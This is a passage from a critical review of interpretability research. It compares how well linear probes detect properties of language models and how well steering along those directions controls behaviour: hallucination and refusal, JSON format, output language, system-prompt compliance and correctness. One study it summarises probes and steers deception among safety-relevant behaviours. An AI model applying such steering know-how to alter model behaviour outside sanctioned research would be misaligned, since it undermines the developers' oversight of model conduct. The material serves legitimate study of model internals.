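Galeone and colleagues did report the random controls for a second behaviour. When asked for data in JSON format, Gemma always put a line of three backticks, the marker for a code block, before the opening brace. It never did so when the prompt told it not to. The researchers subtracted the output row for the backticks from the output row for the brace. The resulting direction separated the two cases and also controlled whether the backticks appeared. When added to layers 20 to 25, it had no effect at strengths below 2.5, and at strengths above 3.5 it removed the backticks from every answer. The JSON stayed valid and the sums it contained stayed correct. None of the 100 random directions had any effect, nor did directions built from ten irrelevant word pairs.

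The researchers could also swap the format by copying activations from layers 20 to 25. When they put activations from a run without backticks into a run with backticks, the backticks disappeared in all ten tests. They describe format as an overlay that the model applies to content it has already computed.

This is a poor comparison for hallucination because the choice of format depends on one token. Near the end of the network, the reading along this direction is roughly the difference between the logits of the brace and the backticks. It therefore measures which of the two the model is about to write, and adding the direction raises that difference almost directly, so it would have been surprising if either detection or control had failed. With hallucination, no single token decides between refusing and making something up. For example, "I" could begin "I don't know of such a country" or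 "I believe the capital is".

### The entity-copying explanation

Galeone and colleagues attribute the weak control over hallucination to Gemma's tendency to copy names from the question. Using the logit lens at layer 25, they found that Gemma gave a probability of about 99% to "Nor", the first token of the invented name "Norlandia". For real things, it gave a similar probability to "The". The part of the activation perpendicular to the direction used to detect hallucination was typically 12 times as large as the part along it, and they attribute most of the perpendicular part to copying. When they removed the part along the detection direction, Gemma still predicted "Nor".

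The factor of 12 is not strong evidence that copying drowns out the signal, because in 2,304 dimensions almost any direction holds only a small share of an activation. For a random direction, the perpendicular part would typically be about 48 times (√2,303) as large as the part along it. Galeone and colleagues also found that the perpendicular part is even more dominant for real things, so its dominance alone cannot explain why Gemma goes wrong on invented ones. And an answer that starts with "Nor" is not necessarily made up, since it could continue "Norlandia is a fictional country".

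The paper also says that copying causes steering along the detecting direction to make hallucination worse. Steering along the difference in means did make it worse, but steering along the direction built from words reduced it. The logit-lens results may describe the last layer accurately, but they do not explain why two equally good detectors had opposite effects.

### Rotating the direction by 15 degrees

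Since the detecting and refusing directions were nearly perpendicular, the researchers tried mixing them:

rotated direction = cos θ × detecting + sin θ × refusing⊥

The term refusing⊥ is the part of the refusing direction perpendicular to the detecting direction, scaled to length one. At 15 degrees, the detecting direction has a weight of 0.97 and refusing⊥ has a weight of 0.26. The combined direction is still close to the detecting direction, but its cosine with the refusing direction rises from 0.12 to about 0.37.

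They picked the angle using 20 questions about invented things and 20 about real ones. Gemma refused 12 of the 20 invented questions without steering, 17 with the unrotated detecting direction, 18 with it rotated by 15 degrees and 16 with it rotated by 90 degrees. They acknowledge that the differences between angles are too small to show that any one is best.

The main test used 115 harder questions at a steering strength of 15. On 30 questions with obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40% to 73%. On 30 subtler ones, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, they rose from 13% to 60%. Gemma wrongly refused one of the 55 questions about real things, about a Bosch painting. At a strength of 10 it wrongly refused none, but refusals reached only 57% on the obviously invented names and 33% on the subtler ones.

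The improvement on the subtler questions is too large to be explained by the small sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 31% without steering and 41% to 77% with it. It is unclear whether the rotation helped, because the researchers never tested the unrotated direction on these questions. That direction had done almost as well on the earlier 20 questions. The false-refusal rate is also uncertain, since one error in 55 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

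### Similar angles, different behaviour

Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented thing, despite a cosine of 0.20. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 40% of them, and both Gemma models mostly made up answers. Galeone and colleagues infer that detection and refusal are separate abilities, because Gemma detects invented things without refusing and Llama refuses without using the detecting direction.

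That inference goes too far. Llama answers questions about real things, so information about which things are invented must reach its output. The low cosine shows only that this information does not pass directly from a direction built from ten words to one built from eight. The researchers concede that it may travel along another direction or through several nonlinear steps.

The paper's steering results also show some control in other models. In Llama, steering against the rotated direction made the model make up answers to 80% of 15 questions about invented things. In Qwen, steering along it raised refusals to 93%. Both models still answered all 15 questions about real things. The steering strength needed was 15 in Gemma, 1 in Llama and 5 in Qwen. Gemma 2 9B was resistant to the edit, and the paper does not report a comparable result for it.

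The results for Llama and for output format both count against using the cosine to predict steerability. Galeone and colleagues propose checking instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The steering direction for format had a detection AUROC of about 1, while the refusing direction detected hallucination with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The idea is reasonable, but two behaviours are too few to test it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses the same link in reverse, choosing a direction for detection from many candidates by how strongly each one pushes a model towards the answer "unanswerable".

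Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, provide more evidence against relying on the cosine. In Qwen3 4B, they found one direction for declining questions about fictional things and another for declining harmful requests. The cosine between them was only 0.19 at the layers where each worked best, yet steering along either direction affected both kinds of refusal.

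### Wrong answers to trivia questions

Roy and colleagues studied ordinary errors instead of invented things. They gave seven models 500 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset, and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. They compared the probes with a score they call output confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
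|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Detection here was far from perfect, and it did not improve steadily with model size. Output confidence did better in the five largest models. The largest gap in the table is 0.10, for Pythia-6.9B, although the paper's text gives it as 0.157. Predicting an error seems much harder than recognising an invented name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar AUROC of 0.73 for predicting wrong answers from a sparse-autoencoder feature in a small Gemma model.

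A probe does have the advantage of working before the model has written anything. At that point the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.66. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B it was higher than at the fourth token of the answer, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038. Contrary to what Roy and colleagues state, the Pythia result does not survive a correction for having tested seven models, because the smallest of the seven p-values would have to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

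To steer the models, the researchers added the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers at the last token of the question, in the layer where the probe worked best. They used strengths of one, two and three standard deviations in both directions. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

Only a correct answer counted as success, so a model that switched from a false answer to "I don't know" would have counted as a failure. Six of the seven models had no instruction tuning, so they may rarely have said "I don't know".

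Roy and colleagues list several kinds of edit that they did not try:

- adding the direction at several tokens
- choosing layers other than the best one for the probe
- switching off sparse-autoencoder features or attention heads
- copying activations from one run into another.

The paper is inconsistent about the layers. Elsewhere it reports that steering at the last layer also corrected nothing.

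An exact zero is odd, because any edit that changes many answers should make a few right by luck. At the accuracies in the table, the seven models together gave about 2,400 wrong answers. If the researchers steered all of these at six strengths, they produced more than 14,000 new answers. The paper reports zero even when models chose their words partly at random, a setting in which a second attempt will sometimes succeed without any edit. The edits may have been too weak to change the text, or there may have been an error in applying them or scoring the answers. It is hard to tell which because the paper does not report how often steering changed an answer and has no random directions for comparison.

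### Does a failed edit show that a model ignores the signal?

Ferrando and colleagues provide the best test of this, because they also worked with Gemma 2 2B. They prompted it with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active only when the model had no information about the subject. They chose features only by how well those features detected this. The best ones were in the middle layers, and detection levelled off around layer 9.

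When they then strengthened the best "unknown" feature in the chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar things. They also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along that feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. The second result matters more because strongly boosting a feature might cause refusals in a way the model doesn't normally use, whereas removing it affects only what the model was already using. So at least one feature that detects unfamiliar things helps produce Gemma's refusals.

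Galeone and colleagues had strengthened a similar feature at layer 22 without any effect. One obvious difference is that Ferrando and colleagues edited the middle of the network, which left many more layers for the edit to act through. They found that strengthening their feature made later attention heads, which normally retrieve facts about a name, attend less to it. Much of that retrieval may already be over by layer 20. Consistent with this, when Galeone and colleagues switched off attention from layer 17 onwards, Gemma still answered 95% of real questions correctly and refused slightly more of the invented ones.

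Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, also found that attention matters when researchers steer models to refuse. The steering vectors acted mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass on. Holding fixed where the heads attend reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%. This mechanism differs from the one Ferrando and colleagues describe, perhaps because refusing a harmful request and admitting ignorance involve different processes. But in both cases, an edit to the last few layers would come after most of the attention layers that might carry its effect.

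Steering strength may matter just as much. Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice as long as the activation, roughly ten times the relative strength that Galeone and colleagues used with their detecting direction. They also steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. Because the experiments differ in several ways, we can't tell which difference explains their different results.

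The examples used to find a direction also affect how well it steers. Itai and colleagues made 64 pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. Adding or subtracting the difference in means from these pairs in the middle layers of Qwen3 4B raised or lowered refusals. A direction from unmatched sets of questions had a weaker effect, and random directions had no consistent one. The difference in means may therefore have backfired in Gemma because it also captured irrelevant differences between the questions. Galeone and colleagues suspected something similar, since the words that direction promoted had no clear theme.

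On trivia questions, steering works better when a refusal counts as success. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by whether a model usually got them right or wrong. They computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations and trained one layer to shift its activations along that difference. Hallucinations on new questions that the model could not answer fell from 51% to 32%, and accuracy on questions it could answer fell from 96% to 90%. Steering without training reduced hallucinations by a similar amount but also lowered accuracy on known questions. So the activations contain a direction that affects whether a model attempts a trivia question, even if no known direction supplies the answer.

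In these more successful experiments, the harder task was to avoid changing other answers. The feature that made Gemma refuse questions about unknown players also made it refuse a question about a famous player. Itai and colleagues' direction also increased refusals of answerable questions. Galeone and colleagues' method caused only one false refusal in 55, but it left many made-up answers in place. An operator with a near-perfect detector would not need to steer, since the system could decline the questions the detector flags.

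### What steering experiments can establish

Galeone and colleagues show that a perfect detector may be a poor choice for steering. Gemma may still use the detected information, because a failed edit rules out only what the researchers tried.

We learn more from a failed edit when another edit succeeds in the same set-up. Steering output format partly provides this comparison, because it shows that edits to layers 20 to 25 can change what Gemma writes. But it involves a single token, so it does not show that those layers are a good place to produce a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues' feature would have been a better comparison, because it was already known to make this model refuse. Roy and colleagues had no successful edit to compare with, so their result of zero could have almost any explanation.

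Both papers are also limited to models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the one model of that size in the first paper was hard to steer. Larger models may be harder to control in this way, or the researchers may not have found the right layers and strength for this one. To find out, researchers would have to steer with the detecting direction, the "unknown" feature and random directions on the same questions, across many layers and strengths, and count both the made-up answers that disappear and the correct answers lost.

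## Steering experiments on other properties: where detection and control agree and where they do not

Hallucination could be unusually hard to steer, or the gap between detection and control could be common. One way to find out is to score the same methods on both tasks across many properties. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla and colleagues called for tests of this kind and argued that researchers should evaluate interpretability methods by intervening with them. Most later studies test one property at a time, and their results range from no measurable control to almost complete control.

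### One benchmark for both tasks

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared more than ten methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2. They used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that express it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary responses for contrast. The detection test also includes texts that use a related word in another sense. If the concept is river banks, such a text might be about a bank that lends money.

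The detection score is the AUROC. A method gives every token a reading, and a text's reading is the highest of its token readings.

For the steering score, Gemma answers everyday instructions while the researchers push its activations towards the concept. Another language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

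score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Steering that makes Gemma write fluently about the bridge but ignore the question therefore scores zero. The researchers chose each steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

The methods ranked differently on detection and steering. Methods that read activations, such as the difference in means, did best at detection. Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, did best at steering, and finetuning came second. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference in means on both tasks. The only activation method that competed with prompting and finetuning was ReFT-r1, a new method that trains a single direction to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time. One direction can evidently do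 both fairly well if it is trained for both. But even the best methods averaged at most about half the maximum steering score.

In this benchmark, a linear probe and the difference in means learn from the same examples and steer in the same way, so they differ only in direction. In later work, the high-capacity probes of Shafran and Geva often matched the difference in means on a rescaled version of the benchmark's score, so ordinary probes rank low because of how researchers usually train them.

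AxBench can show that a method ranks higher on one task than on the other, but not how large the gap is, because the two scores have no common unit. It also tests only whether a model brings up a topic, which is probably easier to influence than a decision or a factual answer.

### Reading one property and trying to change another

People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett looked for it in language models and found that the models' choices depended on how a prompt described earlier gains and losses, but did not follow the human pattern. They then tested whether the distinction between open and settled outcomes drives Gemma 3 4B's choices.

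They took the difference in means at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts, where each pair described the same outcome once as open and once as settled. In 91.1% of 756 new pairs, the settled version had the higher reading. The figure was 80.6% for 324 pairs that also asked the model to choose a wager or an investment risk. It was 92.9% when another model, DeepSeek, wrote the prompts, but that test had only 28 pairs.

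The steering test used the 648 prompts that asked Gemma to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. Steering towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, and steering towards "open" raised it by 12. The median change was zero in every case. About a quarter of the prompts were excluded from the comparison because they lacked valid answers.

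Walsh and Barkett argue that the pushes were not too weak, because a weak push in the opposite direction should still have reversed the effect. But if a push is too weak, its effect may be lost in noise in either direction. On these prompts, the readings for settled and open versions differed by 137 on average. If readings and pushes use the same unit of length, the strongest push, 150, was about as large as that difference, and the only push in the opposite direction, 50, was about a third of it.

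A bigger problem is that the state may have had little effect on Gemma's bets in the first place. Within matched pairs, the difference in the reading was almost uncorrelated with the difference in the wager (0.07) or in the risk level (0.001). If Gemma bets about the same after an open loss as after a settled one, even a perfect switch from one state to the other would barely change its bets. The paper does not report the average difference in betting within pairs, which would show whether this is the case.

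Gemma also did poorly when Walsh and Barkett asked it to label each scenario as open or settled. Its accuracy was 52%, close to guessing. A push of 100 towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" labels from 14% to 20%, and the opposite push lowered it to 12%. The direction may therefore have some influence on what Gemma says about the scenario. However, some of these prompts contained the instruction twice by mistake, and the study has no random directions for comparison.

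Speech recognition gives a clearer example of a mismatch between what researchers detect and what they want to change. Recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) tested whether pushing a disadvantaged group's activations towards those of a better-served group reduces the errors. The experiments used three recognisers (Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2) built, like language models, from stacked transformer layers.

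Probes identified the speaker's sex with F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. Probes scored lower on accent (0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.19 for guessing) and on age, divided into five groups (0.35 to 0.40, compared with 0.20).

Steering barely changed the transcripts. Of the 22 settings the researchers picked after a wider search, nine reduced errors by more than the measurement uncertainty. The largest reduction was 0.68 percentage points, for HuBERT on 36 Spanish speakers, for whom its error rate was 8.7 points higher than for English speakers. In Wav2Vec2, steering male voices towards female ones at layer 4 raised the share that the next layer's probe labelled female from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the error rate rose by 0.12 points.

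Bourrel and colleagues also tested whether steering works best at the layers where probes work best. For sex in Whisper, the correlation between probe and steering performance across layers was 0.004, and the probe did best at layer 9 while steering did best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. Probe performance can therefore help narrow the search for a steering layer in the HuBERT case, but not in the Whisper case.

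These results are weak evidence about whether a model uses its representation of the speaker. The edit did change the output of later probes, at least for a few layers. But word errors are a different outcome with many causes, such as recording quality and speaking speed, and there was no strong reason to expect that making the network represent a voice as female would make its words easier to recognise.

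### Edits that fade and edits in the wrong layer

In the Wav2Vec2 experiment, the shift in the probe's reading had almost vanished by the last layer, where the probe labelled 40.6% of the voices female with the edit and 39.7% without it. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports the same fading in a language model. Adding a probe's direction at one layer changed the reading there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and behaviour stayed the same. When the researchers added the direction over a range of layers, the shift lasted until the output. They suggest that later layers undo an edit made at only one layer.

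Steering can also fail without this fading. In Whisper, after a push towards the female direction, 96.5% of male voices were still labelled female at the last layer of the encoder (the part that processes the sound), but errors fell by only 0.24 points.

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe works best, but this can be the wrong place. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) examined deception and two other behaviours. Steering worked within layers 6 to 15 for all three. Detection peaked within that range only for deception, at layer 12, and peaked at layers 20 and 19 for the other two. The paper reports that the split between reading and steering held for two of the behaviours and reversed for the third.

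### Many directions that predict the same choice

Users sometimes ask a model for something that contradicts its system prompt. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 such conflicts for *How Language Models Choose Sides*. In one example, the system prompt requires JSON and the user requires plain English. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of the conflicts, the lowest share of eight models. Unlike in the study of wagers, the researchers tried to detect the same behaviour they wanted to control, which is whether the model follows the system prompt or the user.

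Three kinds of probe predicted the winner at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The plain difference in means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, a measure that counts both outcomes equally. Logistic regression reached 0.92. The difference in means corrected for the covariance of the activations, the calculation behind the best linear probe in the two-dimensional example, reached 0.97. But a classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 0.80, so the probes should be judged against that baseline, which the best probe beat by 17 points and the plain difference in means by only 1.

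The three directions were not very similar. Their cosine similarity, averaged across layers, was 0.02 between the difference in means and its corrected version, and 0.30 between the corrected version and the logistic regression direction.

The researchers then steered Llama on four of the conflicts, with 768 answers for each setting. They counted only intact answers, because one probe had seemed to double compliance when 98.3% of the output was repeated text. Without steering, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2% of intact answers. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this rate to 15.6%, but also caused refusals and repetition. With probes for single conflicts, the rate was between 11% and 26% at a strength of 5. With the average of those four probes, it was 39.5% at the same strength and 53.0% at a strength of 7.

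Averaging the probes probably helped because each one combines a part common to all the conflicts with parts specific to its own conflict, such as JSON or verb tense, and the specific parts partly cancel in the average. A single probe trained on all the conflicts together pointed in a similar direction but steered less well, because the conflicts with the largest activation shifts dominated it.

Steering hardly changed two of the eight combinations of conflict and side, even at the best strength. Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one case, the system prompt required the present tense, but the steered model switched to the future tense and told a user who wanted to save money that they would find no way to do so. The automatic check counted this as obeying the system prompt because it only looked for past-tense verbs.

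The researchers didn't steer along the ordinary difference in means, so we can't say whether this simplest alternative would have matched the average of four probes. They also didn't steer along random directions, so we can't say how much of the rise strong steering in any direction would produce, although the poor results of the other probes suggest that it would be small. But if they had tested only their best detector, they would have reported that the model's choice could be detected but not controlled.

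*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studies whether programs written by diffusion models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of from left to right, will run correctly. It compares steering with the probe's direction to steering with a direction optimised to raise the probability of the reference program.

### Language and programming language: strong control

Output language is the best example of agreement between detection and control. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences through Qwen 3.5 2B. At each layer, he computed the 150 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. He chose this steering direction only by how well it detects the language.

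Without steering, Qwen used no Chinese characters when answering English sentences. Steering toward Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the charactersChinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. Steering away from Chinese at the same layer cut the share of Chinese characters in answers to Chinese sentences to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for random vectors. Steering from English to Spanish also worked, so the effect doesn't depend on a change of script.

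The pushes were large. A strength of 1 moves the activation by the average distance between the two languages, and the comparison with random directions used a strength of 5. Srivastav's examples of good settings use strengths of 2 or 3 in layers 17 to 23. At the last layer, a strength of 0.5 was enough, but the text tended to collapse into repetition. In a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, random pushes in the late layers also changed the language to some extent.

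Removing the component along the direction gave different results. In the early and middle layers it had no effect, and Qwen still answered Chinese sentences in Chinese. At the last layer it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%, and the model defaulted to English. Information about language seems to be stored in several places, so one direction can be enough to switch the language without being the only thing that maintains it.

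Srivastav's own examples cast doubt on his claim that steering preserves the meaning of the text. Given a Chinese sentence about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize, the unsteered model correctly wrote that Dylan had won it in 2016. When steered towards English at layer 18, the model wrote that he had never received it. The study's measures cover only language and repetition, so they would not detect such an error.

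Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, also steered models between languages, including programming languages. They train a nonlinear classifier on each layer's activations, find the directions in which a change would alter its output most, then give those directions more weight and train it again. The most influential direction at each layer becomes that layer's steering vector. For detection, a second classifier combines the readings from all the layers.

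With Llama 3.1 8B, this method detected hallucinated answers in a standard dataset with 93.8% accuracy. Logistic regression on the best single layer reached 92.8%, so the nonlinear step and the combination of layers added only one percentage point, though they added more on some other datasets.

The researchers asked models to repeat a Python program while pushing their activations towards JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. The directions from trained classifiers, linear or nonlinear, all did better than the difference in means, and the nonlinear one did best. The researchers ran 15 of the programs with top ratings, and 14 worked without changes. For steering between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

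Sadeghi and Becker found the reverse for truthfulness, where the difference in means steered better than the best probe. The two studies tested different properties and edited different numbers of layers. Beaglehole and colleagues added a vector at almost every layer, while Sadeghi and Becker compared directions one layer at a time. We don't know which of these differences explains the opposite results.

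Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that a direction from a classifier can steer a model. For example, a classifier can tell two languages apart by their characters alone, so steering with the direction it finds might not make the model translate one into the other.

The study doesn't quite show that good detection and good steering go together. It scores detection on hallucination, toxicity, harmful requests and untruthful statements, but scores steering only on languages. For hallucination, it gives only examples in which steering makes the model invent things, such as an estimate of the share of forest fires that cause earthquakes. It also doesn't compare its steering with steering along random directions.

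### Correct answers: agreement on a small scale

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models read right and wrong answers to these questions and trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of answer. The probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97 in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters.

In six of the models, they added the probe's direction at every token while the model wrote its own answers. Without steering, Qwen2 7B answered 56% of 617 questions incorrectly. The strongest steering towards "correct" lowered this to 52%, and the strongest steering towards "incorrect" raised it to 61%, a total swing of 9.1 points. Random directions produced a change of 0.8 points, and directions perpendicular to the probe's produced a change of 0.3 points. Across the six models, the swing from the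 probe's direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

The direction clearly has an effect that other directions don't, but it is a weak means of control. More than half of the swing in Qwen's error rate comes from making the answers worse, and the model still gets most of the questions wrong. With 617 questions, each error rate has a standard error of about two points, so the improvement is less certain than the whole swing.

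Cho and colleagues also removed the correctness direction from the activations of five models, and the AUROC fell to chance. They conclude that the direction is necessary, but this test measures whether correctness is still detectable, not whether the model answers worse, so it adds no evidence for control. Their results on another dataset are more informative. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a dataset of hallucinated answers, which is below chance, and a direction trained on that dataset was almost perpendicular to the original one, with a cosine of 0.08. The original probes may have detected the difference between facts and misconceptions, and steering with that direction might not help with other kinds of error.

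Roy and colleagues corrected no wrong answers in their trivia experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that a model often has both the right answer and the misconception available on a TruthfulQA question, so steering can shift it toward the right answer, but steering can't supply a trivia answer that the model lacks. The edits also differed in how many tokens they changed.

### Does control develop later in training?

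The experiments above all used fully trained models. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether, during training, a property becomes readable before it becomes useful for steering. Xun used the Pythia models because their developers published copies from many stages of training. The experiment covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight stages of training, and four kinds of simple task about the form of an answer. Xun fixed the measures and decision rules in advance.

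He followed three quantities:

- how well a probe reads the target property from the activations
- how well the model's own score for the answer separates the two cases
- how far a push along the probe's direction changes that score, compared with random pushes of the same length.

At every model size, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from training step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. The model's own score developed much more slowly. In the largest model, its AUROC started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training. Steering did almost nothing. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, its effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random pushes. Of the other five effects, four were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive. By chance alone, about two of the 48 would fall outside that range.

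Xun concludes that models become readable before they become steerable. The data show that models become readable, but they don't show control arriving later, because steering hardly worked even at the end of training. He reports that reading came first in all 11 cases included in the analysis of order, but the study had 192 cases, and the definition of those 11 already refers to the order in which their milestones occurred. The results didn't settle either of his two registered hypotheses, which were about how the onset of control shifts with model size and with training time.

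The probes could detect the property almost perfectly after less than 1% of the model's training. A model has learned very little by then, so the property is probably visible in the words of the prompt.

The steering result is hard to interpret because the pushes had such small effects. Pushing along the probe's direction changed the difference between two logits by at most 0.016 in any model, which would move a probability of 50% by 0.4 percentage points. Random pushes typically had larger effects than this in the two largest models, 0.029 and 0.033. (Xun says this is true of the three largest, but the figure for the third is 0.012.) He replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength he tried. But without a direction that does change the answers, we can't tell whether the probe's direction is useless or whether pushes of this size at a single place never matter. A repeat on two sizes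 of another model, OLMo 2, gave results in the same direction, which counts as weak support under his own rules.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Property | Detection score | Steering result | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open or settled outcome (Gemma 3 4B) | 91.1% of new pairs in the right order, 80.6% on questions about risk | Median change of zero in wager and risk | Opposite push; no random directions |
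| Speaker's sex, age or accent (three speech models) | Best F1 of 0.94, 0.40 and 0.70 | Error rate down by at most 0.68 points | Probes on later layers; no random directions |
| Target of an answer-format task (Pythia) | AUROC of at least 0.990 | 43 of 48 effects no different from random pushes | Random directions of equal length; plan fixed in advance |
| Whether system or user wins (Llama 3.1 8B) | Balanced accuracy of 0.97, against 0.80 from features of the prompt | System compliance from 13.2% to 15.6% with the best detector, and to 53.0% with an average of four probes | Other probes; check for broken text; no random directions |
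| Correctness (11 models, six of them steered) | AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 | Error rate shifts by 2.8 to 10.0 points in total | Random and perpendicular directions |
| Output language (Qwen 3.5 2B) | None reported | 99.4% Chinese characters, from zero | Random directions of equal length (2.7%); check for repetition; removal of the direction |
| Programming language (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) | None reported | Best ratings of five methods | Other methods; no random directions |

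Control was strongest where the detected property was a visible feature of the text the model was about to write. The directions for Chinese versus English text, for programming languages, and for the JSON format in the experiments by Galeone and colleagues all come from examples of the kind of text that steering is supposed to produce. In the studies of wagers and speech, researchers detected a property of the input and hoped that it governed something else. Correct answers and invented facts are intermediate cases, because success depends on what the model knows as well as on how it writes.

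This doesn't account for the instruction conflicts. In those experiments, the outcome was a visible feature of the text and the probe predicted it well, but steering along the direction that detected it best still failed, while steering along another direction worked. So at least some of the gap between detection and control comes from the choice of direction, as the theory suggests.

The extent of the edit may matter too. The study of wagers edited one layer at the last token. The studies of correctness and programming languages made edits at every token, and the programming language study edited nearly every layer. Speech is an exception, since the speech edits covered the whole recording. Because the studies also differ in property, model and method, we cannot use the table to separate these explanations.

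Researchers also disagree about what counts as control. Cho and colleagues treat a swing of 9 points as evidence that their direction affects the answers, while Galeone and colleagues reduced made-up answers by 30 points and called it failed control. Each conclusion fits the question being asked, since Cho and colleagues tested whether a direction has more effect than a random one, and Galeone and colleagues tested whether it makes the model reliable. If both papers had used Cho and colleagues' standard, hallucination might well have counted as a property where detection and control agree.

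The choice of what to publish probably affects both groups. Srivastav's best settings come from more than a million generated texts across layers and strengths, and Bourrel and colleagues reran the settings that had looked promising. Results picked this way tend to look better than they would on new data. AxBench avoids this problem by choosing the strength on separate instructions. A failure takes less work to find, since a researcher can test one layer and report a gap. Except in AxBench, which drew its concepts from an existing list, researchers also picked the properties themselves, often because they expected a striking result. The number of agreements and disagreements in the table therefore does not show how common the gap is.

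## Instruction experiments: can a model change its own activations when asked?

Researchers change only the prompt to test whether a model can shift its own activations. Most of these experiments use the copying task described earlier. Here, "thinking about" a word means only that the prompt used that phrase and the researchers then measured the word's direction in the activations.

### Thinking and not thinking about aquariums

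*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) ran the test on nine Claude models. One prompt tells the model to copy a sentence, think about aquariums while writing it, and write nothing else. A second version tells it not to think about aquariums.

To get a direction for "aquariums", Lindsey uses a separate prompt, "Tell me about aquariums", takes the activation just before the model starts its answer, and subtracts the average activation for many other words. Lindsey then computes the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at each token of the copied sentence, and does the same with the directions for unrelated words as a comparison.

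In every model, the reading was higher under "think" than under "don't think". In most models, it stayed above the reference level even under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the last layers. Within a sentence, the reading jumped at some tokens, with no obvious pattern.

Promising a reward ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded") raised the reading about as much as a direct request. The gap between positive and negative prompts was much smaller or absent when they only mentioned the word, as in "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". It was also small when the reward depended on the user, rather than the model, thinking about aquariums. So the effect depends on what the model is asked to do, and a "don't" near the word isn't enough to produce it.

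In the Claude 3 models, the reading was still raised at the last layer, which Lindsey compares to a motor impulse to say the word. In Opus 4.1, it had fallen back to the reference level by then, so the representation was "silent". Lindsey suggests that a more capable model may be more confident in its next token, and that this token's representation masks the others.

A replication from July 2026 covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. Every model had a raised reading under "think". Under "don't think", the reading was close to that of unrelated words, though often slightly above it. The replication also tested the idea about confidence by comparing, word by word, the layer where the reading declined with the layer where the model settled on its next token. These layers were significantly related in only two models, so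 the explanation has little support so far.

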